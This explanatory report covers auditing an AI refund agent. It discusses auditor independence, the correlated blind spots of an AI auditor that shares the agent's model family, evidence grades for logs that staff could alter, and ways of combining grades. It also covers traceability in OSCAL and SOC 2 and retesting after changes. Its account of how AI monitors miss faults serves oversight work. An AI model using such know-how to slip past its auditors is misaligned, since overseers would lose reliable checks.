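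The 5.9% is the product of a 9.9% chance that an auditor with the agent's own model catches the fault and a 60% chance that an internal team reports it. The 77.3% is the product of an 85.9% chance of catching the fault and a 90% chance that an external firm reports it. For each of the first two faults, moving the audit to an external firm without changing the model therefore raises the chance that the fault is caught and reported from 5.9% to only 8.9%. An internal team that uses different technology reaches 51.6% for its worst faults.

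Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these inputs rather than measuring them, so the percentages are not detection rates for any real audit. They assumed that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's misses. They used 46% for an auditor with a different vendor's model, based on Kohli's panel, and 5% for the strongest technical setup.

The results depend heavily on these values. The 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as the same-family share varies from 95% to 80% and the internal team's chance of reporting varies from 40% to 80%. If using several vendors' models is no better than using one other vendor's, the 77.3% figure falls to 45.8%, and the figure for the internal team with different technology falls from 51.6% to 30.6%.

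The internal team's two zeros follow from the assumption that ordinary logs never reveal an edit or secret coordination, so they do not depend on these values. A real auditor might still discover an edited log by comparing it with a supplier's emails.

The comparison between the external firm and the internal team depends most on the 90% figure. Kohli's results give some reason to doubt that same-family auditors are so much worse than others. The study's same-family pairs were different versions, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and had a correlation of 0.44, while Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumption for different versions corresponds to about 0.68. If sharing a model family were no worse than using another vendor's model, the same formula would raise the external firm's result from 8.9% to 45.8%. That would be better than the internal team's result if the team's were 30.6%, but worse if it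 were 51.6%. Kohli did not test two copies of the same model, which could well share more errors than two versions do.

The calculation also leaves out human auditors' work, except for their decision whether to report what the AI auditor found. An internal team that does its own testing of the agent could do much better than 5.9%. The calculation doesn't include false alarms either. The case supports checking what an AI auditor shares with the agent before relying on that auditor, but it doesn't justify choosing an internal team over an outside firm on the basis that 51.6% is larger than 8.9%.

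The retailer's auditor can avoid this problem for many faults, such as duplicate refunds, by using a fixed program instead of an AI model. Judging whether a receipt is forged or a complaint is genuine is harder to reduce to fixed rules, so the auditor needs people for that, or a model whose overlap with the agent has been measured.

### AI systems as auditors

An AI auditor is an agent, and Ghanem and Al-Bander grade it by the same rules. They ask who controls it, what technology it shares with the systems that produced the records, and whether anyone could have altered its logs. The substrate grade is 0 if a model audits invoices that a model from the same family drafted, even if no AI agent is under audit.

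Regulators of financial audits already allow auditors to use AI tools. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issued guidance in March 2026, and its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* states that an agentic tool can perform audit procedures, or parts of them, with appropriate human oversight. The FRC warns that a tool may produce poor output, staff may misuse that output, and the method may not comply with auditing standards. It expects firms to manage these risks through the tool's design, certification, staff training and human review. How much firms must do depends on the tool and how they use it.

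ACCA, an accountants' professional body, says in its summary *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* that "the human auditor is always accountable". The PCAOB also stresses human supervision of generative AI. These positions concern financial audits, but the reasons for them apply equally to a security audit of an agent.

Human supervision can be limited in practice. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2025 FRC review of the six largest UK audit firms, which found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of its audits. Five had no indicators for measuring this effect.

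Ghanem and Al-Bander let AI systems gather evidence and suggest explanations at any grade, but they require a signature on the opinion from a named person who has the authority to withhold it. A regulator can discipline that person, and a client can demand an explanation. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. They add that a signature may discourage a lead auditor from acting as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. A lead auditor could just as easily act as a front for an AI system.

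A signature adds little if the signer spends four seconds on it, as the employee who approved the $900 refund did. Before signing, the lead auditor should personally repeat some of the checks that the conclusion depends on. For the refund agent, this could mean sending the $201 request, reading a sample of the receipts that the AI auditor accepted, and checking whether it also accepted a few known forgeries. If it did, the lead auditor should withhold the opinion until people have gone through the other receipts.

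## Grading scales and how grades are combined

A report on the refund agent might give its payment records evidence grade 3, score the $200 limit 75 out of 100 and offer limited assurance overall. These results come from scales that measure different things, so a reader who sees only "75" or "grade 3" cannot tell what it refers to. The 75 is on the scale used by HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security, and it would not rise if the retailer's records became harder to forge.

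| Scale | What it grades | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's depth and coverage | How thoroughly the assessor worked | Basic, focused, comprehensive |
| HITRUST's maturity score | How fully a company has adopted one requirement | 0 to 100 |
| AI Assurance Levels | How much confidence an audit of an AI developer can support | 1 to 4 |
| Evidence grades | Who could have altered a record unnoticed | 0 to 3 |
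| Independence grades | Who controls the auditor, and what technology the auditor shares with the agent | 0 to 3 on each of two scales |

### How thoroughly the assessor worked

NIST's guide to assessing controls grades the assessor's effort by depth and coverage. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of notes on the guide, explains that depth is the rigour and level of detail of an examination, interview or test. Coverage is its breadth. At the basic level of coverage, NIST expects a representative sample of each type of thing assessed.

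An auditor can do well on depth and badly on coverage, or the reverse. Someone who reads every line of the payment tool's code but never opens the old bulk-refund function has worked in depth, but will not notice that the bulk function has no limit. Someone who checks the limit's setting in every system that can pay refunds has wide coverage, but will not notice that the payment tool fails to add up refunds on the same order.

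These values describe only the effort made. A comprehensive test may show that the limit does not work, and a comprehensive interview still produces only asserted evidence.

### How much credit paper earns

HITRUST grades the company's controls. In its two-year certification, called r2, an assessor scores each requirement on five weighted levels. HITRUST set the weights at the end of 2019, when it raised implementation to 40 points, at least twice as many as any other level. *HITRUST scoring 101*, a guide from the advisory firm Wipfli, gives the same weights.

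Under HITRUST (2023), the assessor rates each level by combining strength (how rigorously the company has adopted the requirement) with coverage (the share of the requirement's elements the company meets). The result is one of five ratings, worth 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of that level's points.

Suppose a HITRUST-style requirement on refunds has two elements. The payment tool must block any single unapproved refund above $200, and it must count earlier refunds on the same order. The retailer has a policy and a written procedure that cover both, but it does not measure how well the limit works.

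| Level | What the assessor looks for | Maximum | No limit built | Unrepaired tool | Repaired tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule that requires the limit | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Procedure | Instructions for applying it | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Implemented | The limit in operation | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Measured | Regular checks that it still works | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Managed | A process for fixing what those checks find | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
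| Total | | 100 | 35 | 55 | 75 |

The unrepaired tool meets one of two elements, so it earns half the points for implementation. Documents alone earn 35 points, which is the whole score if nobody built the limit and well over half if the tool is faulty. Under the rubric, a retailer could reach 60 points without a limit by measuring its absence with an independent metric and running a full process for dealing with the problem, though a retailer that did all this would probably build the limit before long.

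HITRUST is stricter about implementation than these totals suggest. Like the PCAOB, it does not accept inquiry alone. For an automated control such as the limit, one test is enough if the assessor checks both the configuration and its effect. For a daily manual control, such as the employee's check of refunds, the assessor must look at 25 days. A repaired control must also run for 90 consecutive days before the assessor can test it. If the retailer repaired the tool on 1 April, its score would stay at 55 until the end of June.

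HITRUST's two one-year certifications, e1 and i1, score only implementation, so a policy that sets a limit would earn no points under either one if nobody had built the limit.

Even from the implementation score, a reader cannot tell what kind of evidence the assessor used. HITRUST accepts inspection of records, observation and technical testing, among other procedures, so two controls can both score 75 when the assessor tested one by attacking it and read old approval forms for the other.

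### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors also tell readers how much confidence to place in their opinion. Outside AI, they usually offer either limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, they do less work and word the conclusion negatively, reporting that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material error. For reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, they gather enough evidence to state a positive opinion.

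An auditor might word the two opinions on the refund limit like this:

- **Limited:** Based on our procedures, nothing has come to our attention that suggests the limit failed in March or April.
- **Reasonable:** In our opinion, the limit operated effectively, in all material respects, throughout March and April.

The check on the refund limit was off for nine days in March, but an auditor who read the setting on 30 April and questioned a few employees could honestly sign the limited opinion. To sign the reasonable opinion, the auditor would need the history of changes to the setting and a list of every order with refunds above $200, either of which could reveal the problem. The assurance a negative opinion gives therefore depends on the procedures behind it, so the report has to describe them.

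The level of assurance describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how well the company did. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They call levels 1 to 4 "limited", "moderate", "high" and "very high" assurance. Their estimates of feasibility date from January 2026.

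| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Example of a permitted conclusion | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through a programming interface, some internal information | Tests for dangerous abilities, limited attacks, document review | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Possible, with early pilots done |
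| 2 | Months at least | Some access to the system's internals, safety documents, decision records, interviews | Repeats of some company tests, extensive attacks, a check that the audited model is the one in use | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release process | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
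| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all infrastructure, inspections at short notice | Hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ most in what the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements and cannot detect where its practice differs from its documents. Some professions would not call this an audit. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likens level 1 to the outside evaluations that AI labs already use. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone and that the samples are representative. Level 3 can expose most concealment,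 as long as the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Level 4 should withstand determined cheating by a well-resourced company, but perhaps not a completely new method of evasion.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and a level 3 or 4 audit several million dollars a year.

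A retailer cannot adopt these levels unchanged. Much of the access at levels 3 and 4 concerns training runs and the use of computing power, and the retailer trains no models. A low level of access can also be enough to settle an important point. An auditor who can only send requests from the agent's account could show within minutes that the payment tool pays two $150 refunds on one order.

Deep access does not guarantee good evidence either. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the two separately because an auditor may see everything inside a system and still be reading records that the company could have altered. The part of the scheme that applies to the retailer is tying each level of work to the conclusion it can support.

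### From many grades to one

An audit produces many grades, but most readers want one result. HITRUST combines grades by averaging, even within a single score. Its *Rubric Scoring* gives the example of a company with an office and two data centres, and a fire protection requirement with four elements. The office meets none of the elements, one data centre meets two and the other meets all four. The average is 50%, so the company gets half the points for implementation even though its office has no fire extinguishers.

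HITRUST also allows a weighted average if the company can justify the weights, for instance by the number of transactions each system processes. Say the payment tool handles 98% of refunds and enforces the limit, while the bulk-refund function handles 2% and has no limit. The retailer gets half the points for implementation with equal weights, but 98% with weights based on transactions, which HITRUST rounds up to full compliance. HITRUST could reject those weights, and it should here, because anyone who wants to steal money will use the bulk function.

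Ghanem and Al-Bander instead grade an audit separately on control of the auditor, shared technology and evidence, and use the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade. If a regulator appoints the auditor (grade 3), but the auditor uses the agent's own model (grade 0) and relies on the agent's reports (grade 0), the overall grade is 0.

Their argument for this weakest-link rule has four premises:

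1. Someone wants the agent to receive a favourable opinion that it does not deserve.
2. That person can choose which of the three protections to attack.
3. Defeating one is enough. An auditor under the company's control may sign anything, an auditor with the agent's technology misses what the agent misses, and altered records can support any story.
4. Equal grades on different scales are about equally hard to defeat.

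If all four hold, the attacker will target whatever received the lowest grade, so any higher overall grade overstates the assurance the audit provides.

The argument applies to attackers, such as the engineer who added a false approval to the log. But many faults are accidental, like the payment tool ignoring earlier refunds, and such faults are no more likely to occur where the audit is weak. For them, the average chance of detection matters more than the worst case.

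The premise that defeating one protection is enough also has exceptions. It holds when every protection has to work, but not when protections back each other up. Suppose the $200 limit fails for 10% of bad requests and the employee's daily check misses 30% of bad refunds. If the failures are unrelated, only 3% get past both, so the two controls together are better than either one. Similarly, an altered refund amount won't mislead an auditor who has the payment processor's own statement.

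Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that equal grades may not be equally hard to defeat. Nobody has calibrated the three scales against one another, and splitting one grade into two on a single scale would change overall grades even if the audits stayed the same. In one of their combinations, control of the auditor gets the lowest grade, but the shared technology reduces detection more in their model.

### Testing the rule on 64 combinations

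Three scales with four possible grades each make 64 combinations. For each combination, Ghanem and Al-Bander used the model behind their procurement example to calculate the worst-case assurance, which is the chance that the audit catches and reports the kind of fault it handles worst. They then compared this with the results of five rules for combining grades, after putting all the values on a scale from 0 to 1.

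| Rule | Combinations it overstates | Combinations it understates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three grades | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Weighted sum, with half the weight on control of the auditor | 90.6% | Not reported |
| Minimum | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Full marks for three grade 3s, otherwise zero | 0% | 35.9% |

For a regulator's auditor who shares no technology with the agent but reads ordinary logs, the grades are 3, 3 and 1, so the mean is 78% of the maximum. The worst-case assurance is zero, because in the model this auditor cannot detect an edited log. The minimum and the product each give 33%, which is closer but still too high.

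The comparison is a weaker test of averaging than it appears from the figures, because the model gives an audit no credit for faults that its records could not reveal. An average grade will therefore almost always look too high.

The minimum is not clearly better than the product either. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the product overstates less often and is slightly better at ranking the combinations from worst to best. Even the mean does nearly as well if the aim is only to rank them by worst-case assurance, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the minimum and 0.71 for the product. The model assumes that people who review their own agent report none of the faults they catch. If they report 20% of them, the mean overtakes the minimum.

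Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the minimum of the three grades as the overall grade because it understates less often than the other cautious rules and is easier to read. An overall grade of 1 means that at least one of the three grades is 1, whereas a product of 9 out of 27 is hard to interpret.

Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that audits with the same overall grade can differ widely in worst-case assurance. For audits with an overall grade of 1, it ranges from 0% for the regulator's auditor with ordinary logs to 51.6% for an internal team that uses different technology from the agent and has attested records. They also compared all 1,158 pairs of combinations with different overall grades. The combination with the higher grade had higher worst-case assurance in 70.5% of pairs and lower worst-case assurance in 5.4%. The two were equal in the other 24.2%, nearly always at zero.

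### Nine tested controls and one policy

The same choice arises when an auditor combines results for different controls. Suppose ten of the retailer's controls form one HITRUST domain, a group of related requirements. Nine have full marks for policy, procedure and implementation and score 75 each. The tenth exists only in a policy document and scores 15. That control could be the $200 limit or yearly training for the support team.

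| Method | If the tenth control is the $200 limit | If it is yearly training |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 69 | 69 |
| Minimum | 15 | 15 |
| Published profile | Nine at 75; the limit at 15, policy only | Nine at 75; training at 15, policy only |

HITRUST requires an average of at least 62 in every domain for r2 certification, so this domain passes. It would still pass, with an average of 63, if three of the ten controls had only a policy and a procedure. However, if a control required for certification scores too low, the company must publish a plan to correct it, and if the score is below 62, the company cannot accept the risk instead of correcting the control. A business partner may find the missing limit in the full report but will not find it on the certificate.

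The minimum highlights the weak control but hides the results of the other nine. The retailer would get the same 15 if all ten controls existed only on paper, so testing the other nine would not raise its result. It could also raise its result from 15 to 75 by persuading the auditor to leave the tenth control out. Auditors who use a minimum therefore need criteria that fix the list of controls in advance. HITRUST keeps a register of requirements that companies should never mark as not applicable, and a rule like that matters more for a minimum than for an average.

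Even the minimum can overstate the chance that all the controls work, because many slightly unreliable controls can bring that chance well below that of the weakest one. Suppose a safe refund requires all ten controls to work, each tested control has a 95% chance of working and the untested one has a 50% chance. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten work is 0.95⁹ × 0.5, or about 32%, compared with a minimum of 50% and an average of 90.5%.

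Only the profile distinguishes a missing limit from missing training, which is the difference that matters for the retailer's losses. The profile also lets the auditor apply the minimum to each conclusion separately. For example, the conclusion that the agent cannot pay out more than $200 per order without approval depends on the limit, the approval process and the agent's permissions. That conclusion fails if the limit exists only on paper. It can stand if the training is the only control that exists just on paper, and the auditor then reports the training separately.

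### Whether to publish a single grade

One argument for publishing only the profile is that readers will treat a single grade as a verdict. Ghanem and Al-Bander's results support this worry. A buyer who requires an overall grade of at least 2 would accept an audit with three grades of 2, which has a worst-case assurance of 45.8%, but reject the internal team at 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that the grade is not reliable enough to use as a threshold on its own.

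The practical argument for a summary is that an insurer with 200 applicants will not study 200 profiles. If auditors provide no summary, the insurer will make its own, perhaps by counting passed tests or averaging scores, and it will know less than the auditors about which results matter. Brundage and colleagues similarly want explicit assurance levels so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit and which assumptions remain untested.

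Ghanem and Al-Bander require every report to include the three separate grades in machine-readable form, and they treat the overall grade as a summary of them. Publishing both is better than publishing either alone, but the insurer still cannot tell from three numbers what might go wrong. The auditor can add that in a few words: "Grade 1 (auditor 3, technology 3, evidence 1): approvals rest on a log that staff can edit." An insurer whose policy excludes fraud by employees might accept that weakness, while a business partner who shares the cost of refunds might ask for a better log first.

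## Linking controls, evidence and findings

Traceability means that someone can follow documented links from a risk to a control, its evidence and a finding, and back again. For example, an insurer that reads the finding "approvals rest on a log that staff can edit" may want to know which log the auditor used, which month it covered, and which version of the agent was running. The auditor can answer quickly only if every finding is linked to its evidence.

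People use the links in both directions. The insurer starts from a finding, such as "the $200 limit works", and traces it to the test that supports it. Before replacing the payment tool, the retailer's engineers look up every finding that depends on it.

AIUC urged the Financial Stability Board to encourage a chain of such links. The chain starts with how much the use of AI matters to the institution and what could go wrong. It then covers the control objective, how the institution built the control, the test method, and the acceptance criterion (the result a test must produce for the control to pass). It ends with the finding, any repairs, the residual risk (what remains once the controls are in place), the approval, and the decision to keep using the system. AIUC wants institutions to apply the chain in proportion to the stakes.

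### The table for the refund agent

The table below extends the refund example in AIUC's response. The control labels come from AIUC-1, but the evidence, dates and results are all invented. The auditor works in September 2026 and applies the standard's July release. "Configuration 14" is the retailer's numbered record of the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and limits in use since 28 July.

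| AIUC-1 control | Evidence | Date | Configuration | Method | Grade | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool authorisation (D003.1) | E-01: the agent's tool list | 7 Sept | 14 | Examine | 1 | Three approved tools, no others | F-1: not met, because of E-05 |
| Limits (D003.2) | E-02: requests for $201, and for $150 twice on one order | 8 Sept | 14 | Test | 2 | Tool refused the $201 and the second $150 | F-2: met |
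| Tool-call records (D003.3) | E-03: August's records, compared with the payment processor's statement | 8 Sept | 14 | Examine | 2 | All 6,120 payments match | F-3: met |
| Human approval (D003.4, optional) | E-04: approvals for all 54 August refunds that took an order past $200 | 8 Sept | 14 | Examine | 2 | An employee approved each one before payment | F-4: met |
| Independent tool-call test (D004.1) | E-05: 40 forbidden calls from the agent's account | 9 Sept | 14 | Test | 2 | **Invented failure:** 39 refused, but the voucher tool issued $20 | F-5: met |
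| Tool authorisation, retest | E-06: the same 40 calls | 16 Sept | 15 | Test | 2 | All 40 refused | F-1: now met |

The evidence grades come from Ghanem and Al-Bander. The retailer's tools sign their records and an outside witness holds the daily roots, so those records are grade 2. The tool list is an ordinary file, so it is grade 1. The dates show when the auditor collected the evidence. For E-03 and E-04, the auditor also has to record the period covered, because records collected on 8 September do not cover that day.

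F-5 is "met" even though the test went badly. AIUC-1 has separate requirements to restrict unsafe tool calls (D003) and to have outside experts test tool calls at least every three months (D004). A test that finds a serious weakness still satisfies D004 if the retailer documents the scope, results and remediation. A reader who sees only "D004: met" could easily conclude that the agent passed, but the link from F-1 to E-05 prevents that mistake.

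The table also helps to identify which records each finding depends on. For each finding, the auditor can set aside one piece of evidence and check whether the rest still supports the finding. Without E-02, nothing supports F-2. The final version of F-1 is still supported without E-01, because the retest showed directly which calls the account could make. The grade 1 tool list therefore does not lower the evidence grade for that conclusion.

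### Following the failure to its end

The tool list in E-01 was accurate, and the model had no voucher tool. But the agent's account also belonged to a customer-service role whose members could issue vouchers. If an engineer had connected the voucher tool to the agent by mistake, nothing else would have stopped the agent from using it. The acceptance criterion was not met because it required all 40 calls to fail and only 39 were refused.

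The auditor then traced the failed control to its possible consequences. The change history showed that the account had belonged to the role since 28 July, so the auditor searched the voucher tool's records from that date. The only voucher issued from the agent's account was the one in the test.

On 14 September the retailer removed the account from the role and gave it three permissions of its own, which created configuration 15. It could instead have added a line to the prompt forbidding vouchers, but the account would have kept its permission. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026), written for audits of companies that connect models and other services, tell auditors to confirm that these companies keep evidence of repairs for future retests. The guidelines' examples of evidence are logs, change tickets and the configurations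 before and after a repair.

On 16 September the auditor repeated all 40 calls, because the new permissions could have closed one gap and opened another. The auditor also looked up an order and requested $201 again, to check that the agent could still do its job and that the limit still applied to its account.

An administrator could still put the account back into a role with too many permissions, so the retailer decided to compare the account's permissions with the approved list every week. The retailer's head of customer service, not the auditor, accepted the remaining risk on 18 September and approved continued use. AIUC suggests recording whether a system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment.

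The final result for F-1 is "met", but a report on how the controls operated from August to September must still record that this control did not work until 14 September. If a table replaced the old result with the new one, readers would not see that the control had not worked for seven weeks.

### What broken links expose

The auditor can make a grid with a row for each control and a column for each piece of evidence, and mark every cell where the evidence supports a finding on the control. An empty row is a control with no evidence. For example, the retailer may claim that staff can pause the agent at any hour, but nobody has collected evidence of this. The auditor should then gather evidence or report the gap, because leaving the row out of the report would make the audit look more complete than it is.

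An empty column means that a piece of evidence is tied to no criterion. Often the evidence is padding, such as a 90-page penetration test of the retailer's public website. But an empty column can also reveal a missing criterion. While reading E-03, the auditor might notice that the agent retrieves customers' dates of birth, which it never needs for a refund. If the criteria do not cover access to data, this observation matches none of them. The auditor should tell the retailer and propose adding a criterion, because discarding the observation would leave the problem in place.

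An untested finding is easy to miss because "met" looks the same whatever supports it. F-2 might link only to the refund policy, or to a checklist on which someone initialled the step "test limit". Background material in PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the US standard on audit documentation, states that the working papers should support initialled steps with proper documentation. Some findings need no test, such as a finding that the retailer has named an owner for its failure plan. The auditor should therefore mark in advance which criteria concern how a control operates, then look for findings on those criteria that have no evidence from a test.

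One document often supports many controls, which is fine in itself. AIUC's mapping of its standard to the Board's twelve recommended practices lists logging controls under seven of them. A diagram in *Assessment Results*, from the documentation for Lula, a tool that automates compliance checks, shows one observation supporting two findings. However, it is risky to count findings that share evidence as separate confirmations. The auditor chose the 54 refunds in E-04 from the records in E-03. If E-03 turned out to be missing a day, F-3 would fail and F-4 would no longer cover all of August. A chain that records how the auditor selected the refunds shows this dependence.

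A working link can lead to an outdated result. Suppose the auditor reused a test of 900 hostile receipts from configuration 12, and the retailer has since switched to a newer model. Anyone who follows the link will find a genuine test with a good result. They can tell that it tested a different model only by comparing configuration numbers. Software can make this comparison every time the retailer changes its configuration, which is one reason to record the number beside each piece of evidence and not just on the report's cover.

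These checks find missing and outdated links, but not weak evidence. For example, every cell in the grid would still look right if F-2 linked only to a $50 refund.

### Recording the chain in OSCAL

The retailer could keep this table in a spreadsheet, but an insurer with 200 applicants would then face 200 different layouts. NIST publishes a common set of machine-readable file formats, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* describes the part used for assessment results, which NIST developed from the reports that assessors write for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and then extended to continuous assessment.

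An assessment-results file separates what the assessor saw from what the assessor concluded:

- An **observation** describes one thing the assessor saw, whether it counts for or against the control. It gives the method (interview, examine or test) and the date of collection.
- **Relevant evidence** connects the observation to the material behind it, such as interview notes, screenshots or tool output.
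- A **risk** describes a weakness and its possible consequences.
- A **finding** draws on observations and risks and can state whether the control met its objective.

This fragment covers the voucher failure as it stood on 9 September. Real files use long random identifiers and have more required fields.

```yaml
observations:
  - uuid: OBS-5
    description: Voucher tool accepted a call from the agent's account
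    methods:
      - TEST
    relevant-evidence:
      - href: "#E-05"
        description: Signed records of 40 forbidden calls
    collected: 2026-09-09T14:10:00Z
risks:
  - uuid: RISK-1
    title: Agent's account can issue vouchers
    status: open
findings:
  - uuid: F-1
    target:
      type: objective-id
      target-id: D003.1
      status:
        state: not-satisfied
    related-observations:
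      - observation-uuid: OBS-5
    related-risks:
      - risk-uuid: RISK-1
```

A reader can follow the links from F-1 to OBS-5 to E-05. The links are stored in only one direction, so going from E-05 back to F-1 means searching for everything that cites E-05. Software does this instantly, but someone with a printed copy of a long report could easily miss a finding.

After the retest, the auditor would add an observation for E-06, change the finding's status and close the risk. According to NIST, the assessor may find that some of the other risks in an assessment were false positives, or adjust the severity of others because of mitigating factors, and the system owner usually enters the remaining risks in a plan of action and tracks them until closure.

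Some features of the format guard against the broken links described above. Every results file must refer to an assessment plan, which identifies the system. Anything the file does not list as a subject of the assessment is out of scope, according to NIST's reference for the format. An assessor can record when results should expire. A file must also get a new identifier and modification time whenever its content changes, so that other software can detect the change, but a dishonest editor could leave both values unchanged. The format can also store a hash of linked evidence, which would expose a substituted file as long as nobody could change the hash too.

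OSCAL has no standard field for Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades. An auditor can add one as a custom property, but NIST does not require software to interpret properties it does not recognise, so an insurer's program might read every finding correctly and ignore all the grades. An OSCAL file's validity also does not depend on the audit method, so a file can be valid whether its finding relies on a single interview or on 40 attempted calls. AIUC considers machine-readable formats useful for comparison but wants the Board to leave them optional. For a retailer with one agent and five controls, a well-kept table is probably enough.

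### The SOC 2 table

A SOC 2 Type 2 report presents the same material for people to read. One part of the report sets out the company's controls against the criteria they address, with the auditor's tests and the results beside them. The auditor writes "no exceptions noted" when every item passed, and otherwise describes the exception. Entries for the refund agent might look like this:

| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
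|---|---|---|
| The payment tool refuses unapproved refunds that take an order past $200 | Requested $201, and $150 twice on one order | No exceptions noted |
| The agent's account can call only approved tools | Called 40 unapproved functions from the account | Exception noted: the voucher tool accepted one call. After a change on 14 September, all 40 calls failed |

A reader can quickly see what the auditor did, which is harder in an OSCAL file. Readers usually get no link to the underlying evidence, so they depend heavily on the auditor's wording. "Inspected the configuration of the limit" and "requested $201" can both lead to "no exceptions noted", although only the second tested whether the limit worked. An exception does not always lead to an unfavourable opinion, because the auditor may conclude that other controls covered the gap. Readers who skip to the opinion can therefore miss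 a weakness that matters to them.

The auditor also decides how much detail the table includes, so it could describe both tests accurately without mentioning that they ran on configuration 14. This may be a small omission for ordinary software, but a reader needs to know an agent's configuration to spot an outdated result. An auditor can solve this by adding the configuration and an evidence identifier to each row, and keeping the evidence in the working papers.

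### Working papers another auditor could follow

Working papers are the auditor's record of the procedures, evidence and conclusions behind a report. The PCAOB requires them to contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what was done, how extensively and with what results, and to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when they did so. This is a good test for audits of AI agents too.

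A stranger could not repeat the test from the note "limit tested, OK" alone. A note with enough detail would record that on 8 September a named tester used the agent's account, under configuration 14, to request $201 on one order and $150 twice on another, and that the payment tool refused the $201 request and the second $150 request.

The PCAOB wants the papers to identify the items the auditor inspected in a sample. If the auditor takes every item above a certain amount, the papers need only name the population and the rule, such as all cheques over $10,000 in October's disbursements journal. E-04 describes its items this way, as "all August refunds that took an order past $200". If the auditor had picked 54 refunds at random, the papers would have to list their order numbers, because nobody could otherwise reconstruct the sample.

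The standard also requires auditors to keep information on significant matters that contradicts their final conclusion, and to record what they did about it. Suppose one tester thought the 16 September retest was too narrow because other roles at the retailer could also issue vouchers. The papers should include that objection and explain how the team resolved it, even if the team's final report states only that the control now works.

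Auditors sometimes discover gaps after they have finished. Under the amended standard, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, they must assemble the final papers within 14 days of releasing the report. After that they may add material but not delete any, and each addition must include a date, the name of whoever prepared it and a reason. An oral explanation is not enough to prove that a test took place if the papers do not show it. These rules make it hard to invent a link between a control, its evidence and a finding after someone asks about it.

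Financial auditors must keep their papers for seven years, a long time to hold customers' complaints and addresses. An auditor of the refund agent can often avoid copying those details. Order numbers, amounts and hashes are enough to identify the refunds in E-04, but a later reviewer can check the approvals only if the retailer keeps the original records.

### Changes that break links

AIUC defines a material change as one "reasonably capable of altering" the importance or risk of an AI use, the effectiveness of a control, the operating envelope or an earlier conclusion. It recommends mapping each change to the affected risks, controls, tests, documents and approvals. When the links between these are already recorded, mapping a change mostly means looking them up.

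| Change | Evidence that no longer describes the current agent | Targeted retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Tests of the agent's behaviour, such as the hostile receipts | The fixed suite of attacks, and some new ones |
| New prompt | The same tests, and tests of which cases the agent passes to an employee | The fixed suite, and the cases for employees |
| New version of the payment tool | E-02, and E-03 as a guide to whether current records are complete | The $201 and $150 requests, and a check that the log contains them |
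| New permission for the agent's account | E-06 | All 40 forbidden calls |
| Approval threshold rises to $500 | E-02 and E-04 | Unapproved requests just above $500, and a sample of new approvals |

The older evidence is still valid for the period it covers. E-04 remains good evidence that employees approved August's large refunds, even if the retailer changes the threshold in October.

AIUC generally prefers targeted reassessment to starting again, provided the institution can show which parts the change did not affect. If the retailer replaces only the model, it can compare hashes of the payment tool's code and settings from before and after the change. Matching hashes show that the limit itself has not changed.

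A new model can affect a control that nobody has changed. The old model may always have sent one refund request at a time, while the new one sends several at once. If the payment tool approves each request before it has counted the others, the refund limit could fail for the first time. The auditor can rely on the old result if the original test included simultaneous requests. E-02 did not include them, so a careful auditor would add that case when the model changes. A control therefore counts as "unaffected" only if it is unchanged and the earlier test covers how the new agent will use it.

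Small changes can also add up. AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of what needs formal approval. If three updates each cut the share of hostile receipts that the agent resists by 9%, none reaches that threshold, but together they cut the share by about 25% (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). The retailer should compare each new version with the last one the auditor tested, as well as with the version just before it.

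Some changes require a decision before any retest. If the retailer wants the agent to start issuing vouchers, giving the agent's account that permission would move the agent outside its operating envelope. AIUC would want the retailer to reconsider both the decision to deploy and the conclusion of the earlier assessment before expanding the agent's use. The auditor would also need new criteria, such as a limit on the value of vouchers, because the old criterion forbade them.

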